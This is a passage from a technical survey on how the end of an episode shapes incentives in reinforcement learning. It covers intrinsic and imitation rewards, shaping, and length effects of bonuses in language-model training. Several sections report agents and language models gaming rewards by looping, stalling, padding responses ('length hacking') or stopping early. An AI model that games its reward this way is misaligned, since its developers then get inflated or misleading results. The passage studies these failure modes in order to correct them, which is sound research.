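Returns can also continue across episodes to reward agents for finding information that is useful later. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2020) defines a lifetime as all of an agent's training, which can include hundreds of episodes. The lifetime return is the discounted sum of all task rewards in a lifetime.

The method uses the lifetime return to train a neural network that produces the agent's intrinsic reward. The network observes the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes and when they ended. The agent learns only from the intrinsic reward, and its own return stops at the end of each episode. After several policy updates, the method estimates how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have affected the lifetime return by altering the agent's learning, then adjusts the network to increase that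 return. Because a lifetime is too long to process at once, the method uses a separate value estimate in place of the task rewards still to come.

This reverses the arrangement in RND.

| | RND with two value heads | Zheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic return | continues across episodes | stops at the end of each episode |
| Task return | stops at the end of each episode | continues for the whole lifetime |
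| What the task return trains | the policy | the intrinsic reward |

One of their test environments shows why the task return has to continue across episodes. A room contains three objects, A, B and C. At the start of each lifetime, their rewards are drawn uniformly from −1 to 1 for A, −0.5 to 0 for B and 0 to 0.5 for C, and then stay fixed. If only the current episode counts, the agent should choose C, because it gives 0.25 on average and A gives 0. An agent that tries A once and C once can then keep choosing the better one, which gives about 0.40 on average. Ignoring discounting, this gives a higher total reward on average than always choosing C if the lifetime has four or more episodes.

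The learned reward produced this behaviour by leading agents towards A and C in the first few episodes, then towards whichever had given more reward, and by discouraging visits to B throughout. When Zheng and colleagues trained the reward network on the episodic task return instead, it did worse in this environment and in two related ones. An episode spent on A can end with a negative reward, which an episodic objective penalises even if the information is useful in later episodes.

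A return that continues across episodes would normally let an agent exploit restarts. Fixing the number of episodes in a lifetime largely prevents this, because every episode the agent ends early for a small reward is one it can no longer use for a large one. Zheng and colleagues used such lifetimes, for instance 200 episodes in a task with a hidden goal. If the number of steps were fixed instead, shorter episodes would leave time for more episodes, and the best policy could again be to collect a nearby reward and restart.

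## Changing what the end of an episode is worth

If the task requires returns to stop at the end of each episode, the done signal sets the value of that end to zero. Designers can correct for this by changing either the rewards within the episode or the value of its end.

### Choosing the zero point

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which trains an agent to perform N different skills without any task reward. The agent draws a skill z at random at the start of each episode and keeps to it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, receives each state s and outputs a probability q(z|s) that the agent is performing skill z. The reward is

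log q(z|s) − log p(z)

where p(z) = 1/N is the probability of drawing that skill. The agent earns more in states that reveal which skill it is using. The term −log p(z), the baseline, is the same in every state. With 50 skills it adds 3.91.

| Probability the discriminator gives to the true skill | Reward without the baseline | Reward with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −0.69 |
| 0.02 (chance) | −3.91 | 0 |
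| 0.5 | −0.69 | 3.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.91 |

Without the baseline, the reward is never positive, and Eysenbach and colleagues state that an optimal agent would end the episode as soon as possible. Including the baseline makes the reward non-negative wherever the discriminator does at least as well as chance, so the agent has a reason to keep the episode going. The top row of the table shows an exception, which can occur early in training, when the discriminator still makes mistakes.

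A thought experiment also supports the baseline. Suppose that episodes never end, but every skill eventually leads to the same dead end, such as a robot with all its sensors broken. The discriminator cannot distinguish the skills there, so the agent receives −3.91 at every step from then on, a discounted total of −391 at γ = 0.99. Restarting the robot saves time but replaces the −391 with zero. Adding 3.91 to the reward at every earlier step restores the original difference in value between working and being broken.

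With the baseline, the designer must decide in advance whether long episodes are good. A perfectly recognisable skill that reaches a goal and ends the episode in 10 steps has a return of about 37, while one that goes on forever has a return of 391. DIAYN with the baseline therefore discourages skills that reach a goal and end the episode quickly. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest removing the baseline where a quick ending is desirable, as in mountain car, where an underpowered car must climb a hill. The size of the baseline also depends on the number of skills, which has nothing to do with survival. With 10 skills the baseline is 2.30 instead of 3.91, so changing that number also changes how much the agent loses by dying.

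### Learning a reward for the absorbing state

Researchers have analysed the problem most closely in imitation learning, where an agent receives demonstrations from an expert instead of a task reward. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a discriminator estimates the probability D that a state and action came from the expert rather than the agent. The agent's reward rises with D, and two common choices are −log(1 − D), which is always positive, and log D, which is always negative.

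Kostrikov and colleagues show what the positive version does in an example with three states. The expert moves from s₁ to s₂ and then to the goal, which ends the episode. The agent can also move back from s₂ to s₁. If it goes around this loop once before finishing, half of its moves are s₁ → s₂, a quarter are s₂ → s₁ and a quarter are s₂ → goal. Half of the expert's moves are s₁ → s₂ and half are s₂ → goal. A fully trained discriminator compares these shares.

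| Move | Expert's share | Agent's share | D | −log₁₀(1 − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ → s₂ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.301 |
| s₂ → s₁ | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| s₂ → goal | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 0.477 |

Writing r(s₁) for the reward of s₁ → s₂ and r(s₂) for that of s₂ → goal, looping is unprofitable only if

r(s₁) < (1 − γ²)/γ × r(s₂)

At γ = 0.99 the right-hand side is 0.0201 × 0.477, or about 0.0096. The discriminator gives 0.301, over 30 times too much. The looping agent's return is 1.06, and the expert's path would have earned it 0.77. (Natural logarithms would multiply all these rewards by 2.3 and leave the comparison unchanged.)

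The remedy in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (DAC) is to treat the time after the end as something that the expert also demonstrated. Kostrikov and colleagues add a marker to every state, which is 1 in the absorbing state and 0 elsewhere, and set all other inputs to zero in the absorbing state. They then append absorbing-state steps to both the expert's and the agent's recorded episodes. The discriminator learns a reward r(sₐ) for these steps as it does for any others, and the return at the last step becomes

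r(s_T, a_T) + γr(sₐ)/(1 − γ)

In the example, suppose D is 0.5 in the absorbing state, so each step there gives a reward of 0.301. Every loop now delays these rewards by two steps. Finishing immediately is worth 30.28 and looping once first is worth 29.98, so the agent does better by copying the expert. Any absorbing-state reward above about 0.15 would have the same effect. Kostrikov and colleagues found that computing the endless sum with the formula was much less stable in practice than letting the agent learn the absorbing state's value by bootstrapping.

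Their experiments show how much the sign of a reward can raise an agent's score without any imitation. They replaced the discriminator's output with a constant 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information from the expert. In Hopper, this agent reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. A high score in a task where falling ends the episode is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from demonstrations.

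A positive reward hinders the agent when the task is to finish quickly. In one task with a simulated Kuka robot arm, the agent had to reach a block in as few frames as possible. In another, it had to push one block next to another. With the positive reward and the usual value of zero for the end of the episode, the agent failed completely despite 600 human demonstrations. DAC learned quickly from human demonstrations of the same tasks.

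This remedy needs demonstrations that show how episodes end, which an agent driven only by curiosity does not have. Using a single absorbing state is also a problem when an episode can end in several ways, because success and failure then lead to the same learned reward. If that reward is 0.301 per step, it contributes about 30 to the return, while the difference between a good and a bad final action may be less than 1.

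### Rewards of both signs

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, leave the end at zero and change the reward to

log D − log(1 − D)

They call this reward neutral, because it is positive when D is above 0.5 and negative when D is below it. Their argument uses an ideal discriminator. Suppose the agent is one step from the goal and can either finish, for a reward of R, or alternate forever between a wrong move and the right move that undoes it. With a positive reward, the wrong move pays 0 and the right one R, so alternating is worth

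γR/(1 − γ²)

This value is R or more when γ is at least 0.618, and it is almost 50R at γ = 0.99. With the neutral reward, a wrong move gives −R and alternating is worth −R/(1 + γ), so finishing is always better. Ending the episode early with a wrong move is also worse than finishing, because the last reward is −R instead of R.

The argument assumes that one right move undoes one wrong move. If a wrong move instead sends the agent back two steps, the agent can earn R twice for every −R, and at γ = 0.99 that loop is worth about 33R. A trained discriminator might penalise such a move by more than R, so the loop may not appear in practice, but having both positive and negative rewards does not rule it out.

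Jena and colleagues tested the rewards in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In the other three, the episode can also end in failure. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one, and opening the blue one ends the episode whether or not the red one is open. In DistShift, touching lava ends the episode. The table gives success rates over 60 episodes, 20 from each of three training runs. "Untrained" means that D was fixed at 0.5.

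| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Positive, untrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Negative | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Negative, untrained | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| DAC | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Neutral | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

Agents with positive rewards clearly showed the survival incentive. They kept going until the time limit in every environment and almost never finished the task. The agent with the untrained negative reward showed the opposite incentive. It solved Empty, where reaching the goal is the only way to stop the penalties, but never solved RedBlueDoors, where opening the blue door straight away stops them sooner. In GoToDoor, Jena and colleagues say that this agent heads for the nearest door, which would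 be red a quarter of the time. They give its success rate as 0.25 in the text but 0.38 in their results table.

DAC's score of 0.26 in GoToDoor is about what an agent would get by opening doors at random, which is expected if its learned reward for ending an episode doesn't depend on which door it opened. Jena and colleagues tested their own version of DAC with a different learning algorithm, so the original may not learn as slowly. The gap between the results for the neutral reward and the trained negative reward is also small, given only three training runs.

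In tasks where the agent has to stay alive, the neutral reward can fail completely. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (Wang, 2021) compared eight reward formulas on simulated robots, with five demonstrations and five training runs for each. The scores below are for GAIL, scaled so that 1 matches the expert.

| Task | Can the agent end the episode early? | Positive | Negative | Neutral |
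|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | yes | 1.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Hopper | yes | 1.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Walker2d | yes | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| BipedalWalker | yes | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| HalfCheetah | no | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| Reacher | no | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Kostrikov and colleagues had already given a likely reason. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy movements, so D is low and the reward is mostly negative (−2.2 per step at D = 0.1). The agent then learns to fall over at once, before it can get good enough to earn positive rewards. In Empty and DoorKey, the same early incentive to end the episode helps, because the agent can do so only by reaching the goal.

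A positive reward was not sufficient either. One of Wang's formulas, e to the power of D, gives a reward between 1 and 2.72. It scored 0.56 in Hopper and about zero in Ant. Wang suspects that it rewards unconvincing behaviour too much early in training. A reward with a large constant part can lead an agent to stay alive without learning to do anything else.

### Shaping terms that cancel

Potential-based shaping adds rewards in a form designed to leave the best policy unchanged. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which might be higher closer to the goal. Each step from s to s′ then pays an extra

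F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced this form in 1999. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what happens to it when episodes end. Over an episode with states s₀, s₁, …, s_N, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount. Everything cancels except the two ends:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

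The agent cannot change where it started, so Φ(s₀) does not affect its choices. It can influence where and when the episode ends, so γᴺΦ(s_N) does affect them. If the potential of every terminal state is zero, this term vanishes and the shaping no longer favors any ending.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states next to a state with potential 0. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the agent receives 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 for reaching the first and 990 for reaching the second. It wrongly prefers the second whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both terminal potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 100 and 0.

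Cancelling only the last step's shaping reward, as Grześ had proposed in earlier work, isn't enough. The sum of the shaping rewards then stops one state earlier and leaves the term γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_N₋₁), so the agent can still gain by approaching the end through a state with a high potential.

With discounting, a nonzero terminal potential also affects the episode's length, even when there is only one way to finish. If the terminal potential is 10 and γ is 0.99, the leftover term is worth 9.0 after 10 steps and 3.7 after 100, so the agent gains by finishing sooner. If the potential is −10, the agent gains by delaying the end.

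A constant bonus of c per step fits the same formula, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Correcting the end of the episode by setting the terminal potential to zero changes the last step's bonus from c to c/(1 − γ). For c = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the final bonus is 1.00, which equals the discounted sum of the bonuses the agent would have collected from that step on if the episode never ended. The discounted total is therefore the same however long the episode lasts. DAC's formula gives the same final bonus if the absorbing state's reward is also c.

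Novelty can serve as a potential too, because Grześ notes that potentials may change during training under mild conditions. The agent would gain reward for moving to a more novel state and lose it when it leaves that state or the episode ends. Ignoring discounting, novelty levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.8 followed by termination would give rewards of +0.3, +0.5 and −0.8, which add up to zero. This removes the incentive to survive, but also any lasting reason to explore. Such shaping can guide the agent only while its value estimates are still wrong. For several standard algorithms, it has the same effect as starting those estimates at Φ.

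Grześ requires a potential of zero wherever a recorded run stops, including at a time limit. This is right if the return also stops there. If the learner bootstraps from the last state, the shaping should keep that state's real potential, because bootstrapping treats the episode as unfinished.

### Episodes of fixed length

If every episode has the same length, the sign of a constant bonus no longer matters. In Wang's results, all eight reward formulas scored nearly the same in HalfCheetah (1.09 to 1.11) and in Reacher (0.89 to 0.92), where the agent cannot end an episode early. The same formulas ranged from complete failure to expert level in the tasks where a fall ends the episode.

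To give every episode the same length, a designer has to let the environment keep running after a failure and keep computing the bonus. A fallen robot, for example, stays on the floor until time runs out. If the software instead fills the remaining steps with zero rewards, it recreates the absorbing state, and the agent again has an incentive to avoid or seek the end of the episode.

Continuing the episode after a fall or a goal wastes data. A robot that falls on step 20 of 1,000 spends the other 980 on the floor, although it may learn to get up. A goal that no longer ends the episode must also give its reward only once, or the agent can collect more by stepping on and off it. Outside a simulator, the episode cannot always continue, because a fall may break the robot.

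### An explicit cost of death

A designer can also leave the value after the end at zero and subtract a penalty from the reward on the fatal step. Unlike the other corrections, this one applies only to deaths, so it can give the agent a reason to avoid dying without also giving it a reason to avoid the goal. The designer has to know which endings are deaths, and the agent usually has to die many times before it learns to expect the penalty.

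*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016) applies the penalty before the catastrophe happens. A separate network learns to recognise states within a certain number of steps of a catastrophe, and the agent receives a penalty for entering them. In Adventure Seeker, a toy problem where the agent has only a few steps to escape danger, the penalty covered the last five steps before a catastrophe. All agents with the penalty stopped dying within 14 runs, but they still had to die first to provide the network with examples.

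In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025), Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues gave a memory network 38 short image sequences that approached a fatal state and 38 that did not. During training, the agent received a negative reward based on how closely its last few observations resembled the dangerous sequences, but only when the similarity exceeded a threshold. For comparison, they also used an older version that judged single images and had no threshold, so its reward was at least slightly negative at every step.

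The test used Sidewalk, a 3D environment in which the agent must reach a goal. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty. Episodes lasted at most 150 steps. The last column is the mean fear reward per episode divided by the mean episode length.

| Agent | Mean episode length | Fear reward per episode | Fear reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fear reward | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Single images, always negative | 61 | −29.6 | −0.49 |
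| Sequences, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | −0.05 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | −0.03 |
| Sequences, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | −0.09 |

When the reward meant to prevent death was negative everywhere, it roughly halved how long the agent survived. Sanchez and colleagues explain that it penalized the agent for every step it stayed alive, which made ending the episode the best policy. The mean task reward was near zero for all five agents, so the short episodes almost always ended in the street rather than at the goal. This is direct evidence that a negative intrinsic reward can shorten episodes, although these agents had hardly ever found the goal, so ending an episode early didn't mean giving up a reward they had learned to expect.

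A threshold makes the reward zero in safe places, so the agent is penalized only near danger. It is another way to choose the zero point. With thresholds of 0.25 and 0.60, agents lived longer than the one without fear. The evidence is modest, since it comes from five runs per setting in one environment, and with a threshold of 0.95 episodes were slightly shorter than without fear. Living longer did not solve the task either, since the best task reward any fear agent reached was 0.08, while an earlier method that started from an optimal policy averaged 0.77.

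### Matching the remedy to the task

The right correction depends mainly on what the designer knows about the ways an episode can end.

| Situation | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long episodes are always good, or always bad | Shift the bonus up or down by a constant | Wrong incentive if the task changes |
| Demonstrations are available and episodes end in one way | Learn a reward for the absorbing state | Cannot easily separate success from failure |
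| Demonstrations are available and both success and failure end the episode | Use a reward of both signs | Agents may quit early in tasks that require survival |
| The extra reward should only speed up learning | Use potential-based shaping with a terminal potential of zero | Gives no lasting reason to explore |
| A simulator can run on after failure | Fix the episode length | Wasted steps after each failure |
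| Only certain endings are harmful, and the designer can identify them | Penalise those endings, or the approach to them | Needs deaths or examples of danger to learn from |
| Restarts are free and exploration is the aim | Let intrinsic returns continue across episodes | Little caution about dying |

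## Exploration bonuses for language models, which choose when a response ends

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In reinforcement learning, each response is an episode, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The model can end an episode at any step by choosing the stop token, whereas a game agent must first reach a goal or a fatal spot. An incentive to prolong or end episodes can therefore directly change the length of the model's responses.

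### The stop token as termination

In mathematics training, the model typically receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of c for every token. Such training usually doesn't discount later tokens, so a response of T tokens receives cT on top of the reward for its answer. If c is positive, a longer response therefore receives a higher total reward for the same answer.

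With c = 0.001, a correct response of 400 tokens earns 1.4, while a response that runs to the limit of 8,192 tokens without answering earns about 8.2. With c = −0.001, the same correct response earns 0.6, and a correct guess in 10 tokens earns 0.99. Guessing in 10 tokens then earns more on average than reasoning for 400 tokens and always being correct, provided more than 61 percent of guesses are right.

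### Scoring responses against each other

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method for language models, computes advantages without a value estimate. The model writes a group of several responses to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in that response.

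Suppose four wrong responses differ only in length and each token earns 0.001.

| Tokens | Total bonus | Minus the group mean | Divided by the standard deviation | Average bonus per token, minus the group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | −0.15 | −1.34 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.2 | −0.05 | −0.45 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.3 | +0.05 | +0.45 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.4 | +0.15 | +1.34 | 0 |

Subtracting the group mean doesn't remove the incentive, because it takes 0.25 from every response regardless of length. The model learns to write responses more like the 400-token one. A bonus of −0.001 reverses all the signs, and the model learns to write shorter responses.

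Dividing by the standard deviation makes the problem worse when all the answers are wrong or all are right. The rewards then differ only in the bonus, and even a bonus a thousand times smaller would give the same scores of −1.34 to +1.34. If only the responses of 100 and 300 tokens were correct, the four scores would be +0.76, −1.19, +1.19 and −0.76. Correctness then affects the scores most, but the longer of two correct or two incorrect responses still scores higher.

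In a game, the designer could let the intrinsic return continue into the next episode. GRPO has no value estimate for the next prompt, so designers have instead changed how they combine the bonuses within a response. Averaging over tokens gives every response in the example the same score. But if novelty declines during a response, averaging can favor short responses. If the first 100 tokens each get a bonus of 0.002 and the next 100 each get 0.001, continuing past the first 100 raises the total bonus from 0.2 to 0.3 but lowers the average from 0.002 to 0.0015.

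### A count bonus averaged over tokens

*Count Counts* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces MERCI, which adapts the visit-count bonus to language models. Like game screens, long texts almost never recur exactly, so MERCI estimates the counts with a second network trained to predict random coin flips. Each time a state occurs, the method draws 20 new values of +1 or −1 and trains the network to output them. The network can't predict the flips, so its best output is the average of all the flips drawn for that state. After N visits, the average squared value of this output is 1/N, which is close to 1 for a new state and close to 0 for a familiar one. The network also gives similar outputs for similar texts, so the estimate works for states that have never occurred.

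Zhang and colleagues treat 1/N as the variance of the reward estimate at each token. They argue that a method should add up the variances and then take the square root, instead of adding up their square roots. If every token has a variance of 1, a response of H tokens earns a bonus of √H instead of H. This weakens the preference for length but doesn't remove it, since a response of 400 tokens still earns twice the bonus of one with 100.

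The formula they use in training also divides by the response's length l before taking the square root:

B = √((1/l) × sum of the retained values of 1/N)

This division removes the preference for length as long as the same share of tokens counts in each response. MERCI retains tokens in three stages:

1. It keeps only the tokens with the highest bonuses in each response, the top 30 percent in the mathematics experiments.
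2. It drops isolated tokens and keeps runs of neighbouring ones.
3. It removes material that does not help solve the problem, such as needless code, repetition, and rare characters that the model produces only to collect the bonus.

MERCI then standardises B within the group, replaces negative results with zero, and adds a weighted version to the ordinary advantage. It caps the bonus at half the size of that advantage, so an advantage of +1 can rise to at most +1.5, and one of −1 to at most −0.5. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the ordinary advantage is 0, so the cap removes the bonus. These are the groups where the bonus could otherwise have the most influence on length.

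Zhang and colleagues say that MERCI led to shorter, more focused reasoning, but they plot response length without giving averages. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, models trained with MERCI solved 67.4 percent of problems in at least one of several attempts, compared with 65.8 percent for plain GRPO. The share fell to 63.8 percent without MERCI's third filter, and to 63.2 percent when each token received its own bonus instead of a share of the response's bonus. Both changes made accuracy worse than with plain GRPO, but without the response lengths we can't tell whether the models had learned to write needlessly long responses.

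### Bonuses for the diversity of whole responses

A bonus can also depend on comparisons between complete responses. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a response for differing from the others in its group, using two measures. Text diversity is 1 minus BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, averaged over the other responses. Equation diversity is the share of a response's formulas that appear in no other response.

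Both measures depend on length, even though neither adds up a reward per token. Suppose there are four responses of different lengths, where each longer one repeats the shorter ones word for word and then continues, with a new formula every 10 tokens.

| Tokens | Text diversity | Equation diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 300 | 0.43 | 0 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The shortest response here has the highest text diversity, because BLEU lowers the similarity score of a text shorter than the one it is compared with. The longest response has the highest equation diversity, because it is the only one with formulas that don't appear in the others.

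Hu and colleagues use diversity as a shaping potential and present a proof that this leaves the best policy unchanged. But their formula leaves a term γᵀd at the end of a response, where d is the diversity of the finished text. Grześ showed that potential-based shaping cancels only if the terminal potential is zero, so this bonus can change which response is best. When γ = 1, the bonus is a reward of d for the whole response.

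Hu and colleagues compared a diversity bonus for correct responses only, for wrong responses only, for all responses, and for all responses with a length penalty. When wrong responses could earn the bonus without a length penalty, responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. They attribute this to the model using long responses to collect more diversity reward. Adding the length penalty prevented the growth in length, but accuracy stayed poor. Giving the bonus only to correct responses avoided both problems, and this became part of their method. In the main experiments, responses were usually 1,600 to 1,800 tokens long.

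This is the most direct evidence that an exploration bonus can lengthen responses, though Hu and colleagues show the growth only as a curve. In their standard settings, the bonus had a weight of 0.1 and diversity was capped at 0.65, so the bonus could add at most 0.065 to a reward of 1 for a correct answer. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably explains how such a small bonus could have such a large effect. When every answer is wrong, only the bonus makes their rewards differ, and the division enlarges those differences.

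Responses were shorter with a diversity reward in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which trained models to answer questions from the perspectives of several people. The training rewarded both accuracy and a length-normalised mix of diversity measures, such as varied vocabulary and sentence patterns.

| Training | Average response length (words) |
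|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example reasoning | 1,572.9 |
| The same, then GRPO without the diversity reward | 849.5 |
| The same, then GRPO with the diversity reward | 657.8 |

Responses were a further 23 percent shorter with the diversity reward, but most of the shortening happened without it. Wang and colleagues noticed that the fine-tuned models tended to repeat answers. Repeating answers lowers this kind of diversity score, so the reward may have shortened responses by discouraging repetition.

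Entropy bonuses could also affect length. Because tokens are discrete, an entropy bonus at every token is never negative and would reward longer responses. No experiment seems to have isolated this effect, or to have reported how response lengths differ between a summed novelty bonus and an averaged one.

### Rewards for single reasoning steps

The evidence is stronger for process rewards, which rate each step of a solution and usually come from a separate network called the process reward model. The model being trained collects these rewards while writing a response, so they create the same incentives as novelty bonuses, although they don't reward novelty. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that a model can reach a very high return by repeating unnecessary steps.

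Process rewards can also make it better to stop early. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, give an example from training with nine steps, of which the first three plan a solution and the other six carry it out. The rewards were

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32

The total is 2.54, but the first four steps alone give 3.61. A model trained to maximise the sum would therefore score higher by stopping after the fourth step, before it has solved the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on summed rewards learned to plan without solving, and training collapsed almost at once.

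Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest reward of any step. Extra steps of average quality then earn nothing, and the possible range of the return no longer grows with the number of steps. But another step can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so the model still has a reason to stop early. In the example, stopping after four steps raises the minimum from −0.70 to 0.75. A reward for the correct final answer can counteract this incentive, and they got their best model by using such rewards for a small part of the training.

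Cheng and colleagues also saw models reduce their responses to one step or none. They link the one-step responses to a baseline calculated per step, and avoid them by using a baseline calculated per token and normalised by the maximum response length. Subtracting a positive baseline at every step penalises solutions with more steps, as with the centred bonuses described earlier. A response with few steps can still be long, because a model can write one very long step.

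*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* tests two other corrections, Clip and Delta. Clip caps high rewards so that most steps receive 0 and only poor ones receive a negative reward. Delta sets the reward to the difference between the ratings of neighbouring steps, so that later ratings cancel out of the return. With either correction, the model can no longer raise its return by adding well-rated steps at the end.

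A process reward can also be negative at every step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, gives the formula log q, where q is the estimated probability that a step is correct. Like other log-probability rewards, this one is usually negative even for good steps. At q = 0.9, the reward is about −0.11 per step and −1.05 for ten steps, which outweighs a reward of 1 for the correct answer. A model trained on the sum of these rewards gains by leaving out steps, even correct ones.

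### Paying for length on purpose

Some designers deliberately reward longer responses because extra reasoning gives the model more chances to find the answer. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models exploiting rewards meant to encourage longer and more complex reasoning, and calls this "length hacking".

*LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks* (2026) tried a reward that guided responses towards a target length. The responses reached the target, but the model did not use the extra space to solve the task accurately. The proposed alternative pays for length only when the answer is correct, and only up to the target. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) applies the incentive to wrong answers instead, with a penalty of

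η × (target length − actual length)

for wrong responses shorter than the target, where η is a positive scale. Correct responses and wrong ones beyond the target receive no length reward, so the incentive has a limit even when the model can't solve the problem.

A length reward can also change sign during training. *Not All Tokens Matter* (2025) rewards length at first to encourage exploration, then penalises it once performance levels off. It argues that accuracy rises with length up to some point and then stays flat, so further tokens are wasted. *Beyond Token Length* (2025) warns that a penalty per token can lead the model to drop its reasoning entirely late in training, so it counts paragraphs instead.

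### Other reasons why responses change length

Response length can change a lot without any bonus per token or step, so growth in length during training is weak evidence of a survival incentive. Harder problems may need more reasoning. The model may also learn that checking its work leads to more correct answers.

The training loss can also favor long responses, even without a bonus. The standard GRPO loss divides each response's contribution by its length. If a wrong response has an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.01 in a 100-token response but only −0.0025 in a 400-token one, so training discourages each token of the longer response less. Among correct responses, the division favors short ones, because each of their tokens gets more encouragement. Averaging a bonus over tokens doesn't correct this, because the loss still divides by length.

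Responses can also grow longer because the judge prefers long answers. In *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write instructions for practical tasks, the main reward was a pass or fail for the whole answer. Two models averaged 130 and 149 tokens without a separate reward for matching the reference length, and 98 and 97 with it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that process reward models can have a similar bias, rating longer steps more highly even when the logic is the same.

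Responses can also shrink without a negative bonus. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) rewarded a model only for labelling content correctly, and the model's explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. The model could label content correctly without a long explanation, so writing one did not increase its reward.

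## How survival incentives distort the results of exploration experiments

Researchers usually judge an exploration bonus by the game score of the agent it trains. But in many games the score grows with the length of play, and any positive reward makes an agent play longer when its return counts no reward after death. A high score may therefore come from the bonus being positive rather than from seeking novelty.

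### Scores that grow with survival

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks and loses a life by missing the ball. The ball hits bricks only while the player keeps it in play, so surviving and scoring are nearly the same task, and a reward of +1 per living step is enough for a high score. Burda and colleagues say that the done signal leaks information about the true reward, and they complain that earlier experiments without task rewards had neglected this.

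An agent's score is its average points per step multiplied by the number of steps. An agent that earns 0.01 points per step and survives for 200 steps finishes with 2 points. If a positive reward teaches it to survive ten times as long, it finishes with 20 points, even if it scores no faster.

Burda and colleagues don't name the studies they have in mind, but the Mario experiment of Pathak and colleagues fits the description. Pathak and colleagues tested whether random numbers drawn from uniform, Gaussian or Laplacian distributions could replace curiosity. They ran this test in the Doom maze, where finding the vest ends the episode and a survival incentive would hurt performance, but they report none for Mario, where a survival incentive would help. Their results for Doom without a goal reward are less likely to be distorted by a survival incentive, because every episode on the map they used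 for that training lasted 2,100 steps and the agent could not reach more rooms by living longer.

When success ends the episode, the distortion reverses, and a useful bonus can look worse than it is. This may have happened in a version of the invisible-path task in which Malegaonkar and colleagues gave the agent a reward of 0.1 for each step of progress. E3B lowered the average success rate of the five networks with memory from 0.486 to 0.386, while NovelD raised it to 0.512. Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the drop to E3B's larger bonus, which they think draws the agent away from a task reward that already guides it well.

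The incentive to prolong the episode is another possible cause of the drop. In two other versions of the task, E3B gave a bonus of about 0.020 per step and NovelD about 0.002, both with a weight of 0.03. With γ = 0.995, the discounted total of these bonuses over an endless episode would be about 4 for E3B and 0.4 for NovelD, compared with 1 for the goal. The study did not include an agent with a constant bonus of 0.020, which would have shown how much of the drop this incentive could explain.

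### Atari games without the done signal

In their curiosity study, Burda and colleagues trained agents without the done signal in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., two simulated robot tasks, two-player Pong and two mazes. They used the Atari scores only to evaluate the agents.

The study compared several kinds of features as the basis for the curiosity bonus. Inverse-dynamics features come from a network trained to predict which action the agent took between two successive observations, so they mainly capture things the agent can influence. Random features come from a network whose random initial weights never change.

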